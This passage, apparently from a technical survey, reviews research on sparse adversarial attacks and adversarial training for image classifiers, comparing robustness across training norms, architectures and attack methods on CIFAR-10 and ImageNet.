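- With a certificate, report the confidence level, the number of copies and the number of pixels shown, along with accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier can gain certified pixels by showing fewer of them to the base network, and lose many correct answers in the process.

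## Does training against dense perturbations protect against sparse ones?

Research on robustness has focused on l-infinity and l2 attacks, so most adversarially trained image classifiers learned from dense perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this training helps substantially against an attacker who can change five pixels, but very little against one who can change 20. Results differ between studies partly because they tested different pixel budgets, and partly because the early attacks were weak.

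### Early answers

Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to compare two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The median successful attack changed 1.27% of the pixels (about 13 of 1,024) on the network with ordinary training and 2.44% (about 25) on the one trained against l-infinity attacks. They called the difference slight and concluded that l-infinity training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations.

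However, the count had nearly doubled, so the same figures could support the opposite conclusion. The figures are also loose upper limits on the minimum number of pixels needed. In a test on 100 images, the multi-pixel version of the one-pixel attack needed a median of only 0.2% of the pixels on the ordinary network, or about two pixels, which makes SparseFool's 13 roughly six times too high. Without a similar check on the robust network, we can't infer much about the ratio of the true minimum counts from the ratio of 25 to 13.

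Other early work found that a model's robustness ranking depends on the norm. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* compared a well-known l-infinity-trained network with one that had about a hundredth as many parameters and was trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The smaller network was more robust on CIFAR-10 when medium to large numbers of input values changed. The paper's pixel-swap test chooses swaps at random, so it measures tolerance of noise more than resistance to an attacker.

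Kotyan and Vargas, whose tests ranked ResNet and CapsNet in opposite orders, recommend testing every model under both l0 and l-infinity limits. They propose four levels for each: 1, 3, 5 and 10 changed pixels, and changes of 1, 3, 5 and 10 intensity steps. They leave out l1 and l2 because a limit on the total change does not control where the change falls. In their example, an attack makes an image unrecognisable with an l2 distance of 356 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than the distance of about 442 produced by turning a single colour pixel from black to white.

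### CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels

Stronger attacks now allow a better comparison. The table groups CIFAR-10 networks by training method. The accuracies without an attack and the sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) results come from *Sparse-PGD*, which used the whole test set. The Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) results come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which used 1,000 or 2,000 test images per network.

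| Training | Networks | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy at k = 20, sAA | Robust accuracy at k = 20, GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Against l-infinity attacks (limit 8/255) | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% | 3.1% to 5.0% |
| Against l2 attacks (limit 0.5) | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| Against l1 attacks (limit 12) | 2 | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% | – |
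| Against PGD0, an early sparse attack | 2 | 77.5% and 90.0% | 2.4% and 4.5% | – |
| sAT (against Sparse-PGD) | 1 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES (against Sparse-PGD) | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

XCiT, a fifth l-infinity-trained network, keeps 8.5% under GRS.

Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain these gaps. Dividing each network's accuracy under GRS by its accuracy without an attack gives the approximate share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. This share is 3% to 6% for the four l-infinity networks, 7% to 13% for the l2 networks, 41% for sAT and 65% for sTRADES. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy are also not necessarily more resistant to sparse attacks. Two large l-infinity-trained networks label about 92% of unaltered images correctly and have 3.1% and 3.4% accuracy under GRS, while two smaller ones label 85% and 87% correctly and have 5.0% and 4.6%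 accuracy under GRS.

The advantage of l2 over l-infinity training is not consistent. Two research groups each trained the same architecture against both norms. In one pair, the l2 version withstands GRS on 7.5% of images and the l-infinity version on 3.1%. In the other pair, the figures are 6.4% and 5.0%, but the l-infinity version leads by 4.2% to 3.9% when an image counts as broken if either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeds.

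### The choice of budget

Testing at 20 pixels alone misses most of the benefit of dense training. The next table shows robust accuracy at several budgets under an earlier version of GRS, which performs about as well as the final version on CIFAR-10.

| Pixel budget | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | 45.2% | 22.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
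| Trained against l2 attacks | 59.6% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| sAT | 71.2% | 57.3% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

At five pixels, l-infinity training raises robust accuracy from 5.8% to 45.2%, and l2 training raises it to 59.6%. At 30 pixels, both networks fail on almost every image.

The same experiments roughly indicate the minimum number of pixels an attack must change. Changing three pixels is enough to push the ordinary network's accuracy below 50%. The same drop takes at most five pixels on the l-infinity network, ten on the l2 network and 15 on sAT. Dense training therefore raises the typical minimum by a few pixels. This is a large relative gain, consistent with the near-doubling that SparseFool found, but it barely raises accuracy in a test that allows 20 changed pixels.

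### ImageNet

The benefit is smaller on ImageNet. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a standard ResNet-50 and four networks trained against l-infinity attacks. Three of those four are named after their developers, Salman and Wong. The table shows robust accuracy under GRS on 1,000 images.

| Network | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
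| ResNet-50, Salman | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, Wong | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, Salman | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| XCiT | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

At 20 pixels, the three ResNet-50 networks perform too similarly to tell apart with 1,000 images. At 50 pixels, the robust networks are ahead by three or four percentage points, which is more than would easily arise by chance. They still misclassify over 92% of the images.

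Robust accuracy may understate the effect of the training here. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the adversarially trained networks probably start with fewer correct answers. Suppose an ordinary network labels 75% of unaltered images correctly, an adversarially trained one labels 60% correctly, and both label 17% correctly under attack. The ordinary network has then kept 23% of its correct answers and the adversarially trained one 28%. An adjustment of this size would make the training look somewhat better, but the networks would still not be robust.

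XCiT does far better than the others, but its training may not be the reason. It is a transformer, while the others are convolutional networks, and the experiment included no XCiT with ordinary training to compare it with. XCiT is also the best of the l-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10, so its architecture may account for part of the difference.

### Why the training norm matters

The limits used in dense training cover few of the changes that a sparse attacker can make. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes each channel by about 32 times the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, and the l2 distance of about 1.73 is more than three times the usual limit of 0.5. Even perfect robustness within either limit therefore would not guarantee robustness to a one-pixel change.

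The total change, by contrast, is 3 (1 per channel), only a quarter of the l1 limit of 12 in the first table. A model that withstood every perturbation within that limit would also withstand any change to four pixels. *Sparse-PGD* suggests that l1 training does best among the dense and l1 methods because an l1 limit is close to a limit on the number of changed values. If each value can change by at most 1, the smallest convex set containing every change to k values consists of the perturbations whose total change is at most k and whose individual changes are at most 1. The l1 limit is therefore the closest convex substitute for a limit on the count. Attacks within an l1 limit also tend to be fairly sparse, so l1 training exposes the model to something like a sparse attack.

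The linear models A and B from the first section show how the training norm can affect the weights. A sparse attacker has to change two inputs in A, whose weights are uneven, and three in B, whose weights are all equal. The two models are equally robust to l-infinity attacks, but B withstands an l2 change about 1.2 times as large as A does, and a total change twice as large.

Training against l-infinity attacks does not favour B, even though B is harder to attack with sparse perturbations. Training against l2 attacks favours B, and training against l1 attacks favours it more strongly. The best sparse-AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 follow the same order, with l1 training first, l2 second and l-infinity last.

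Weight decay usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 9 for A and 6 for B, so it also favours B. This may help explain why the small network with strong weight decay performed well when many values were swapped. Real networks are not linear, and the networks in these comparisons differ in more than their training norm, so the example only offers a plausible mechanism.

### Training on sparse attacks

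A more direct approach is to train on sparse perturbations, which requires a fast attack. Random search is too slow. When *Sparse-PGD* limited Sparse-RS to 20 steps per training image, the resulting models had hardly any robustness. PGD0 is fast enough, but it finds weak perturbations, and models trained on it do worse at 20 pixels than those trained on l1 attacks.

The sAT and sTRADES networks use 20 steps of Sparse-PGD instead. While sAT is ordinary adversarial training, the sTRADES loss has two parts: the error on the unaltered image, and a penalty for giving different outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions. Three changes adapt the attack to training:

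- For each batch of images, the training procedure picks either the projected or the unprojected version at random. Running both would double the cost.
- The attack may change more pixels in training than in the later test. The CIFAR-10 networks trained at 120 pixels for a test at 20.
- The attack waits for ten steps without a change in its chosen pixels before drawing new ones at random, instead of three. With only 20 steps available, frequent restarts would leave too little time to improve a promising set.

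The gains also appear on other datasets. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT kept 61.2% of 500 test images correct at a budget of 200 pixels, while an ordinary network kept none correct. On a traffic-sign dataset with a budget of 600 pixels, sAT kept 85.4% correct, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network.

### Patches break the same networks more easily

The patch results in *Sparse-PGD* show that some of these figures are much too high. The researchers attacked the CIFAR-10 sTRADES network with two 3×3-pixel patches, which together change at most 18 pixels. This is within a budget of 20, so the network's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels cannot exceed its robust accuracy against the patches.

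The patch attack reduced robust accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 61.7% for sparse-AutoAttack and 58.0% for GRS. True robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore about 47% or lower. The patch attack had far fewer places to search because it was limited to patches, and it found errors that the searches over scattered pixels had missed.

The gap on ImageNet-100 is much larger. sAT had scored 61.2% against other attacks with a budget of 200 pixels, but it scored 10.0% against two patches of ten by ten pixels, which also change at most 200 pixels. Most of its apparent robustness at that budget came from the other attacks failing to find successful perturbations within it.

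Sparse training still helps on CIFAR-10. Even 46.7% is far above the l1-trained networks' 17%, and patch attacks might lower the 17% too. The ImageNet-100 result supports a much weaker conclusion, because an ordinary network scores 4.0% against the same two patches, six percentage points below sAT.

### Why one-step training fails

Training on 20-step attacks takes a lot of compute, so developers training against dense perturbations often save time by using an attack with a single gradient step. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried single-step training with Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

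The sAT network suffered from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One version, trained at a budget of 20 pixels, correctly labelled 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

With l-infinity and l2 training, this failure usually arises because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. To test whether size was also the problem here, Zhong and colleagues kept the attacked pixels the same and shrank the changes to between 10% and 80% of their full size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the size of the changes explained few of the errors that the one-step attack missed. The attack was changing the wrong pixels, which hardly overlapped with those chosen by sparse-AutoAttack. Two remedies designed for dense training,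 GradAlign and ATTA, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

Allowing changes to more pixels during training makes it more likely that they include the ones a strong attack would choose, but it also made one-step training unstable. With a training budget of 120 pixels, the network labelled only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly.

Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the training loss. Training moves the network's parameters in small steps and works best when the gradient changes little from one step to the next. With sparse attacks, a tiny change in the parameters can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one. The researchers prove a bound of the form

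change in gradient ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters before and after a step, δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for each, and A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second can stay large if the worst perturbation jumps to other pixels.

The possible jump from one perturbation to another is largest for sparse attacks. Two perturbations of 120 colour pixels each can be up to 26.8 apart in l2 distance, if they share no pixels and every value changes by 1. The maximum distance is 6.9 for an l1 limit of 24, 3.5 for an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and 1.0 for an l2 limit of 0.5.

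These are worst cases, so Zhong and colleagues also measured real networks. They computed the training gradient once with a one-step attack and once with a many-step attack. The two gradients were 15.8 apart for sparse attacks, even with a budget of one pixel, and less than 0.001 apart for each of the other norms.

### Smoothing the loss

Their remedy combines two ways to make the loss smoother. Soft labels replace a label such as "certainly a cat" with probabilities spread over several classes. A trade-off loss averages the error on the unaltered image with the error on the attacked one:

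loss = (1 − α) × loss on unaltered image + α × loss on attacked image

Only the second part depends on the attack, so when the attack jumps to other pixels, the resulting change in the gradient is multiplied by α. A small α therefore makes training more stable but puts less weight on robustness.

Soft labels improved robust accuracy more than the trade-off loss did in the experiments. The trade-off loss alone gave a robust accuracy of 2.6% and did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. Soft labels built from the network's own earlier predictions raised the robust accuracy of one-step sAT from 0.0% to 29.3%. The best one-step method reached 63.0%. It used the sTRADES loss, which already includes soft labels and a trade-off loss, together with these additional soft labels and random noise in the training images.

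| CIFAR-10 training method | Training time | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy at k = 20, sAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sTRADES | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| 20-step sTRADES with extra soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Best one-step method | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

The smoother training may also make robustness easier to measure. On the original sTRADES network, Sparse-PGD is much weaker than Sparse-RS because of gradient masking. On the best one-step network, 67.2% and 67.7% of the images are still correctly classified after the two versions of Sparse-PGD, compared with 65.4% after Sparse-RS. Gradients therefore appear to be much more useful to an attacker on this network. A patch attack could still lower the network's accuracy, as it did for the original sTRADES.

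### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Sparse training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scores 93.9%, sTRADES 89.8% and sAT 84.5%. On ImageNet-100, sAT scores 86.2% and an ordinary network 83.0%, but the test used 500 images, so the difference could be due to chance. On the traffic signs, the scores are 99.8% and 99.9%.

The smoothing techniques more clearly trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. When Zhong and colleagues added the extra soft labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points and ordinary accuracy fell by 7.6. On CIFAR-100, the same additions raised robust accuracy at ten pixels from 50.2% to 55.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 70.9% to 63.8%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model will face an attack.

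### Can one model resist both kinds of attack?

Sparse and dense robustness can conflict, and in some cases no classifier can have both. Suppose an input has four elements, each between −1 and 1, and belongs to one of two equally common classes:

- class P: (1, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)
- class N: (−1, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03)

One attacker can change every element of the input by up to 0.06, and another can change one element by any amount. A classifier that uses only the first element withstands the dense attack but always fails under the sparse one. The reverse is true of a classifier that takes a majority vote among the signs of the last three elements.

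No classifier can avoid this conflict. The dense attacker can turn an input from class P into (1, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03) by lowering the last three elements by 0.06 each, and the sparse attacker can turn an input from class N into the same point by changing the first element. Any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs. The same problem occurs at (−1, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) with the classes reversed, so the robust accuracies under the two attacks cannot add up to more than 100%.

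Real images are less extreme, and the CIFAR-10 results at five pixels show that dense training can improve sparse robustness, though it does not always do so. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* cites earlier work in which a well-known l-infinity defence for MNIST performed worse than an undefended network once the attacker had slightly more freedom. The paper also lists vulnerability to five randomly flipped pixels among that defence's weaknesses.

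Even training against one type of sparse attack only partly protects against another. On CIFAR-10, the sTRADES network trained on scattered pixels correctly classifies 26.7% of images under attack by a single 5×5-pixel patch, compared with 55.9% for one trained on such patches. The main experiments on sAT and sTRADES cover only scattered pixels, rows and patches, so they do not measure how much l-infinity or l2 robustness a network loses when trained on sparse attacks alone.

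## Do attacks on more robust models change more of the input?

Two studies from 2026 compare the perturbations that fool ordinary networks with those that fool adversarially trained ones. Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks spread over much more of the image. Shirian and colleagues found that forcing attacks to spread out often makes them less successful against adversarially trained networks but has little effect on their success against ordinary ones. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies set the strength of their attacks differently, which alone could explain the disagreement.

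The answer also depends on which kind of robustness a model has. When Scionis and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 models under the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity measures, a different model came first under each.

### Attacks that lower accuracy by the same share

Duhme and colleagues attacked nine architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on four image datasets. They tested networks with both ordinary and adversarial training. Each attack limited the lp norm of the perturbation, for values of p from 1 to 2. They set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its value on unaltered images, for example from 90% to 30%. This makes the attacks about equally effective on every network.

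They measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, and used three other measures for smoothness, or how gradually the change varies across the image. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but both sparsity measures also peaked near 1.3. For adversarially trained networks, that peak was the highest value in the range. The l1 norm (p = 1) therefore did not produce the sparsest perturbations, despite its reputation for sparse solutions.

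Duhme and colleagues also counted how many pixels the attacks changed for p = 1 and p = 1.01. Adversarial training generally raised this count, and attacks on the adversarially trained networks changed almost the entire image. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks and forces successful perturbations to alter more of the input.

### Larger budgets and leftover changes

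An attack usually needs a larger budget to make a more robust network lose the same share of its correct answers. The table gives an idea of how large the difference can be, using published CIFAR-10 results from Shirian and colleagues for an ordinary network and from Croce and Hein for three adversarially trained ones. All the tests limited the total change to the input, summed over channel values that run from 0 to 1.

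| Network | l1 budget that leaves about a third of the correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | below 4 |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks | below 8 |
| Trained against l2 attacks | between 8 and 12 |
| Trained against l1 attacks | above 12 |

The attack on the l1-trained network would need more than three times the budget of the attack on the ordinary network. As explained earlier, the best linear step with an l1 budget of ε changes about 2ε channel values in a random image. Tripling the budget should roughly triple the number of changed values, even if both networks respond to the same parts of the image.

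A higher count under these conditions can still reflect real robustness, since the attacker needed a larger total change. But it doesn't show that robustness improved more against sparse attacks than against dense ones, which would require comparing the gains under each.

The attacks also did not try to minimise the count. Duhme and colleagues used l1-APGD at p = 1 and switched to Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01. The second attack comes from Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. At each step, it finds the perturbation within the limit that would raise the attacker's objective most if the gradient stayed constant, then moves part of the way towards it. If wᵢ is the gradient for element i, and no element reaches the end of its valid range, that perturbation changes each element in proportion to

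|wᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

The exponent concentrates the steps. The table shows how much an element changes relative to the element with the steepest gradient.

| p | Exponent | Gradient 90% as steep | Gradient 50% as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 100 | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1.3 | 3.33 | 70% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 50% |

For any p above 1, every element with a nonzero gradient changes at least slightly. At p = 1.01, an element whose gradient is half the size of the largest changes by about 10⁻³⁰ of the largest change. That amount is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to an ordinary pixel value, so whether an element counts as changed can depend on rounding.

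The number of changed elements also tends to grow as the attack runs. Each new image is a weighted average of the previous image and the proposed one, so an element that changed early moves back towards its original value but seldom returns to it exactly. If different elements have the steepest gradients at different steps, the perturbation can eventually cover most of the image, even though a few large changes cause most of its effect.

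Duhme and colleagues are also inconsistent about which of the two attacks gives sparser perturbations. In two passages they describe the perturbations from l1-APGD as less sparse than those from Auto-Frank-Wolfe, and the pixel counts support this for most models. But they state the opposite in the sentence that introduces those counts. They attribute the peak at p = 1.3 mainly to the different behaviour of the two attacks. The switch between attacks happens between p = 1 and p = 1.01, so it could explain a jump there, but not why sparsity is higher at 1.3 than at 1.01.

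Attacks that directly limit the number of changed pixels give a very different impression of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, changing 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels is enough to make networks trained against l-infinity or l2 attacks misclassify most of the images they would otherwise get right. An attack that changes nearly every pixel may therefore be changing more than it needs to.

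### Limiting each change at a fixed budget

Shirian and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and varied how concentrated the perturbation could be. Their attacks had to satisfy three conditions:

- The total change is at most B.
- No channel value changes by more than a cap, c.
- Every value stays between 0 and 1.

With c = 1, the cap has no effect, because no value can change by more than 1. Lowering the cap removes some perturbations from the allowed set and adds none, so the best possible attack can only become weaker or stay the same.

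After each step, the attack finds the closest perturbation that meets all three conditions. This joint projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every proposed change, sets negative results to zero, and limits the rest to the cap and the valid range. It increases the subtracted amount until the total fits the budget. In the following example, the budget is 1, the cap is 0.4 and the valid range has no effect.

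| Method | Resulting changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Limit the total only | 0.667, 0.267, 0.067, 0 | 1 |
| Limit the total, then clip to the cap | 0.4, 0.267, 0.067, 0 | 0.733 |
| Joint projection | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1 |

Clipping afterwards leaves about a quarter of the budget unused. The joint projection reallocates that quarter to other elements, and the attack can then use the gradient at the new point to improve the result further.

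Attacks succeed much more often when they respect the cap during their search than when their finished perturbations are clipped to it. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 labels correctly, the l1 version of the FMN attack succeeded on 3.83% when its perturbations were clipped to 16/255 afterwards, and on 91.94% when it respected that cap throughout. For l1-APGD, the rates were 46.72% and 92.21%. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success rate more because FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation, which lies close to the decision boundary, so removing even a little of the change can make the attack fail.

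### What ordinary networks tolerate

In the main experiment, Shirian and colleagues tested caps of 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255. For each network and attack, they selected the smallest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. If an uncapped attack succeeds on 90% of images, it must still succeed on at least 85.5% under the selected cap. They call the curve of success rate against cap size a perturbation-concentration frontier.

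They ran three attacks on each of six networks with ordinary training, for 18 combinations. The third attack, SLIDE, is an l1 method that changes only the elements with the steepest gradients at each step. All 18 combinations met the 95% requirement at a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its uncapped success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and effective support, a soft count of the changed elements, rose by 177%.

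The table gives the results for three of the networks, with budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

| Network | Attack | Uncapped success | Selected cap | Success at that cap | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | l1-APGD | 96.9% | 8/255 | 93.0% | 269% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 89.3% | 32/255 | 88.1% | 31% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | FMN | 96.4% | 16/255 | 95.0% | 137% |
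| ResNet-50, ImageNet | l1-APGD | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% | 743% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SLIDE | 86.3% | 8/255 | 83.4% | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FMN | 89.7% | 8/255 | 88.8% | 240% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | l1-APGD | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% | 649% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SLIDE | 71.1% | 8/255 | 68.3% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | FMN | 76.0% | 16/255 | 74.0% | 166% |

On the WideResNet, the selected cap is different for each of the three attacks, even though the network and the budget are the same, so the cap can't depend on the network alone.

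Part of the rise in effective support follows from the cap. If no element changes by more than c, effective support is at least the total change divided by c. For example, an attack with a total change of 20 and a cap of 4/255 must have an effective support of at least 1,275. The informative result is that the attack still succeeds under the cap.

A capped attack could also look less concentrated because it uses less of the budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the total change in each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that total as its budget. For l1-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.0157 with the cap and 0.4569 without it, and the median effective support was 1,769.5 with the cap and 215.2 without it. The uncapped attack also succeeded on 96.95% of these images with the matched budget.

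This is good evidence that a network can be vulnerable to perturbations of very different shapes, so finding a concentrated perturbation doesn't mean the network is vulnerable only to concentrated ones.

The 95% requirement depends on how well the uncapped attack searches. On ViT-B/16, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Removing the cap still allows all the same perturbations, so the uncapped attack failed on many images where a successful perturbation existed. At the selected cap of 4/255, the attack's success rate is 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85.4% of the highest rate measured at any cap.

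More searching narrows the gap between capped and uncapped attacks. On 700 ImageNet images, l1-APGD initially did 4 percentage points better on ResNet-50 with a cap of 64/255 than without one, but the difference fell to 2 points after five runs. On CIFAR-10, stronger versions of l1-APGD and FMN still kept about 96% of their uncapped success at the selected cap, so weak searches don't explain the main result there.

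### Mixed results for robust networks

Shirian and colleagues ran l1-APGD and SLIDE on four adversarially trained networks. The table gives the results for the three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 4.

| Network | Attack | Uncapped success | Selected cap | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, trained against l1 attacks | l1-APGD | 8.7% | 32/255 | 53% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, trained against l1 attacks | SLIDE | 7.8% | 64/255 | 4% |
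| PreAct ResNet-18, trained against several norms | l1-APGD | 12.1% | 64/255 | 4% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, trained against several norms | SLIDE | 12.8% | 64/255 | 3% |
| XCiT, trained against l-infinity attacks | l1-APGD | 28.5% | no cap | 0% |
| XCiT, trained against l-infinity attacks | SLIDE | about 21% | 64/255 | 7% |

On the fourth network, an XCiT trained on ImageNet, l1-APGD again met the requirement only without a cap, while SLIDE was just as successful with a cap of 4/255 as without one. The two attacks would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network is vulnerable to spread-out perturbations.

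Across all the tests at these budgets, the median selected cap was 8/255 for ordinary networks and 64/255 for adversarially trained ones. When the requirement was 99% instead of 95%, the median was 32/255 for ordinary networks and no cap for adversarially trained ones. Attacks on the robust networks therefore seem to depend more on large individual changes.

However, the attacks succeeded on very different shares of the images. Without a cap, l1-APGD fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on 96% of the images it had labelled correctly, but fooled the l1-trained network on only 8.7%, or about 750 images. Those are probably the images on which the l1-trained network was most vulnerable. The selection rule allows a loss of 5% of them, which is only 38 images.

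An attack on a robust network also needs more of its budget. With a budget of 4, an attack that needs a total change of only 1 can use the budget inefficiently and still succeed, but one that needs 3.9 has to put nearly all its change where the gradient is steepest. Results on the ordinary networks fit this explanation. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget, the selected cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight.

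### The same two models can produce both results

A linear example shows how the two designs can give opposite impressions. Suppose two models have the same eleven weights, one of 2 and ten of 1. Each input can change by at most 1, in the direction that lowers the margin. The models differ only in their starting margins, which are 1.5 for the weaker model and 2.8 for the more robust one.

First, suppose the attacker uses the smallest total change that succeeds. On the weaker model, it changes the input with the largest weight by 0.75, which lowers the margin by 1.5. On the robust model, it changes that input by 1 and another by 0.8, which lowers the margin by 2.8. The attack on the robust model changes twice as many inputs.

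With a budget of 2, the tightest cap that still allows the attack to succeed is 0.125 on the weaker model and 0.8 on the robust one. On the weaker model, changing all eleven inputs by 0.125 lowers the margin by exactly 1.5, which is enough. On the robust model, the attacker needs to change the input with the largest weight by 0.8 and spread the other 1.2 over the rest, which lowers the margin by 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8.

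| Test | Weaker model | More robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed with the smallest successful total | 1 | 2 |
| Tightest successful cap with a total of 2 | 0.125 | 0.8 |

Attacks on the robust model appear more spread out in the first test but appear to need more concentration in the second, even though the two models have identical gradients. A difference in margin alone can therefore produce the pattern in both studies. Adversarial training may also change the gradients, but neither study's design separates that effect from the difference in margin.

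### Convolutional networks and transformers

Duhme and colleagues also compared architectures by looking for the value of p that best combined sparsity and smoothness. They scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, found the lowest score at each p, and chose the p for which that lowest score was highest. For example, a p with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 is better than one with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, because its lowest score is higher.

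For convolutional networks, the best p was about 1.3 after either ordinary or adversarial training. For transformers, it was usually between 1.4 and 1.5 and varied more. An exception was Swin-T v2, a transformer that processes an image in local windows, whose best p averaged 1.3 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training. Because the score combines sparsity with smoothness, a higher best p doesn't by itself mean that attacks on transformers are less sparse.

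The pixel counts are more direct evidence. Near p = 1, attacks on transformers, especially the ViT models, changed a high percentage of the pixels. Duhme and colleagues take this to mean that these models are inherently more robust to attacks with small p. But an attack on a more robust transformer would also need a larger budget to cause the same drop in accuracy, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between training methods.

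At a fixed budget, the difference is less clear. In Shirian and colleagues' ImageNet tests, l1-APGD and SLIDE each have the same selected cap for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, while FMN's is 8/255 for ResNet-50 and 16/255 for ViT-B/16. Without a cap, all three attacks succeed less often on ViT-B/16, though for l1-APGD the incomplete search explains at least part of the gap.

Earlier work disagreed about which architecture is more robust to sparse attacks. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found standard vision transformers more robust on 100 images altered by the saliency-map attack. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reported the reverse for an attack on 256 scattered pixels, about 0.5% of the image. Robust accuracy in that test also varied among the three ResNets, from 1.3% to 23.6%.

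A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and processes each as a unit. *Patch-Fool* (2022) suggested that transformers resist changes to a few pixels in a patch better than convolutional networks do, but may be more vulnerable when an attacker changes the whole patch. This hypothesis does not explain the 256-pixel result, where the changed pixels could lie anywhere in the image.

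Some apparent differences between models may come from training. Olivier and Raj tested a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks and found that its robust accuracy was 0% and that successful perturbations had a rarity of 0.183. The rarity was almost the same for a ResNet-18 trained with similar data augmentation, which doesn't suggest that the transformer was harder to attack.

### Attack, budget or model?

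A perturbation depends on the attack's search method, the input and the model, as *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) points out. The search method can have a large effect. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with the same small l1 budgets. After ten steps, projected gradient descent had changed an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 channel values, while a basic Frank-Wolfe attack had changed an average of 2.8.

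Few of these attacks succeeded. Even at the largest budget, 64/255, accuracy fell only from 94.37% to 94.19% under projected gradient descent and to 92.08% under Frank-Wolfe. The counts therefore mostly describe failed perturbations, but they show how much the shape of a perturbation can depend on the algorithm. The counts also depend on the number of steps, with the Frank-Wolfe count rising from 1.0 after one step to 2.4 after five.

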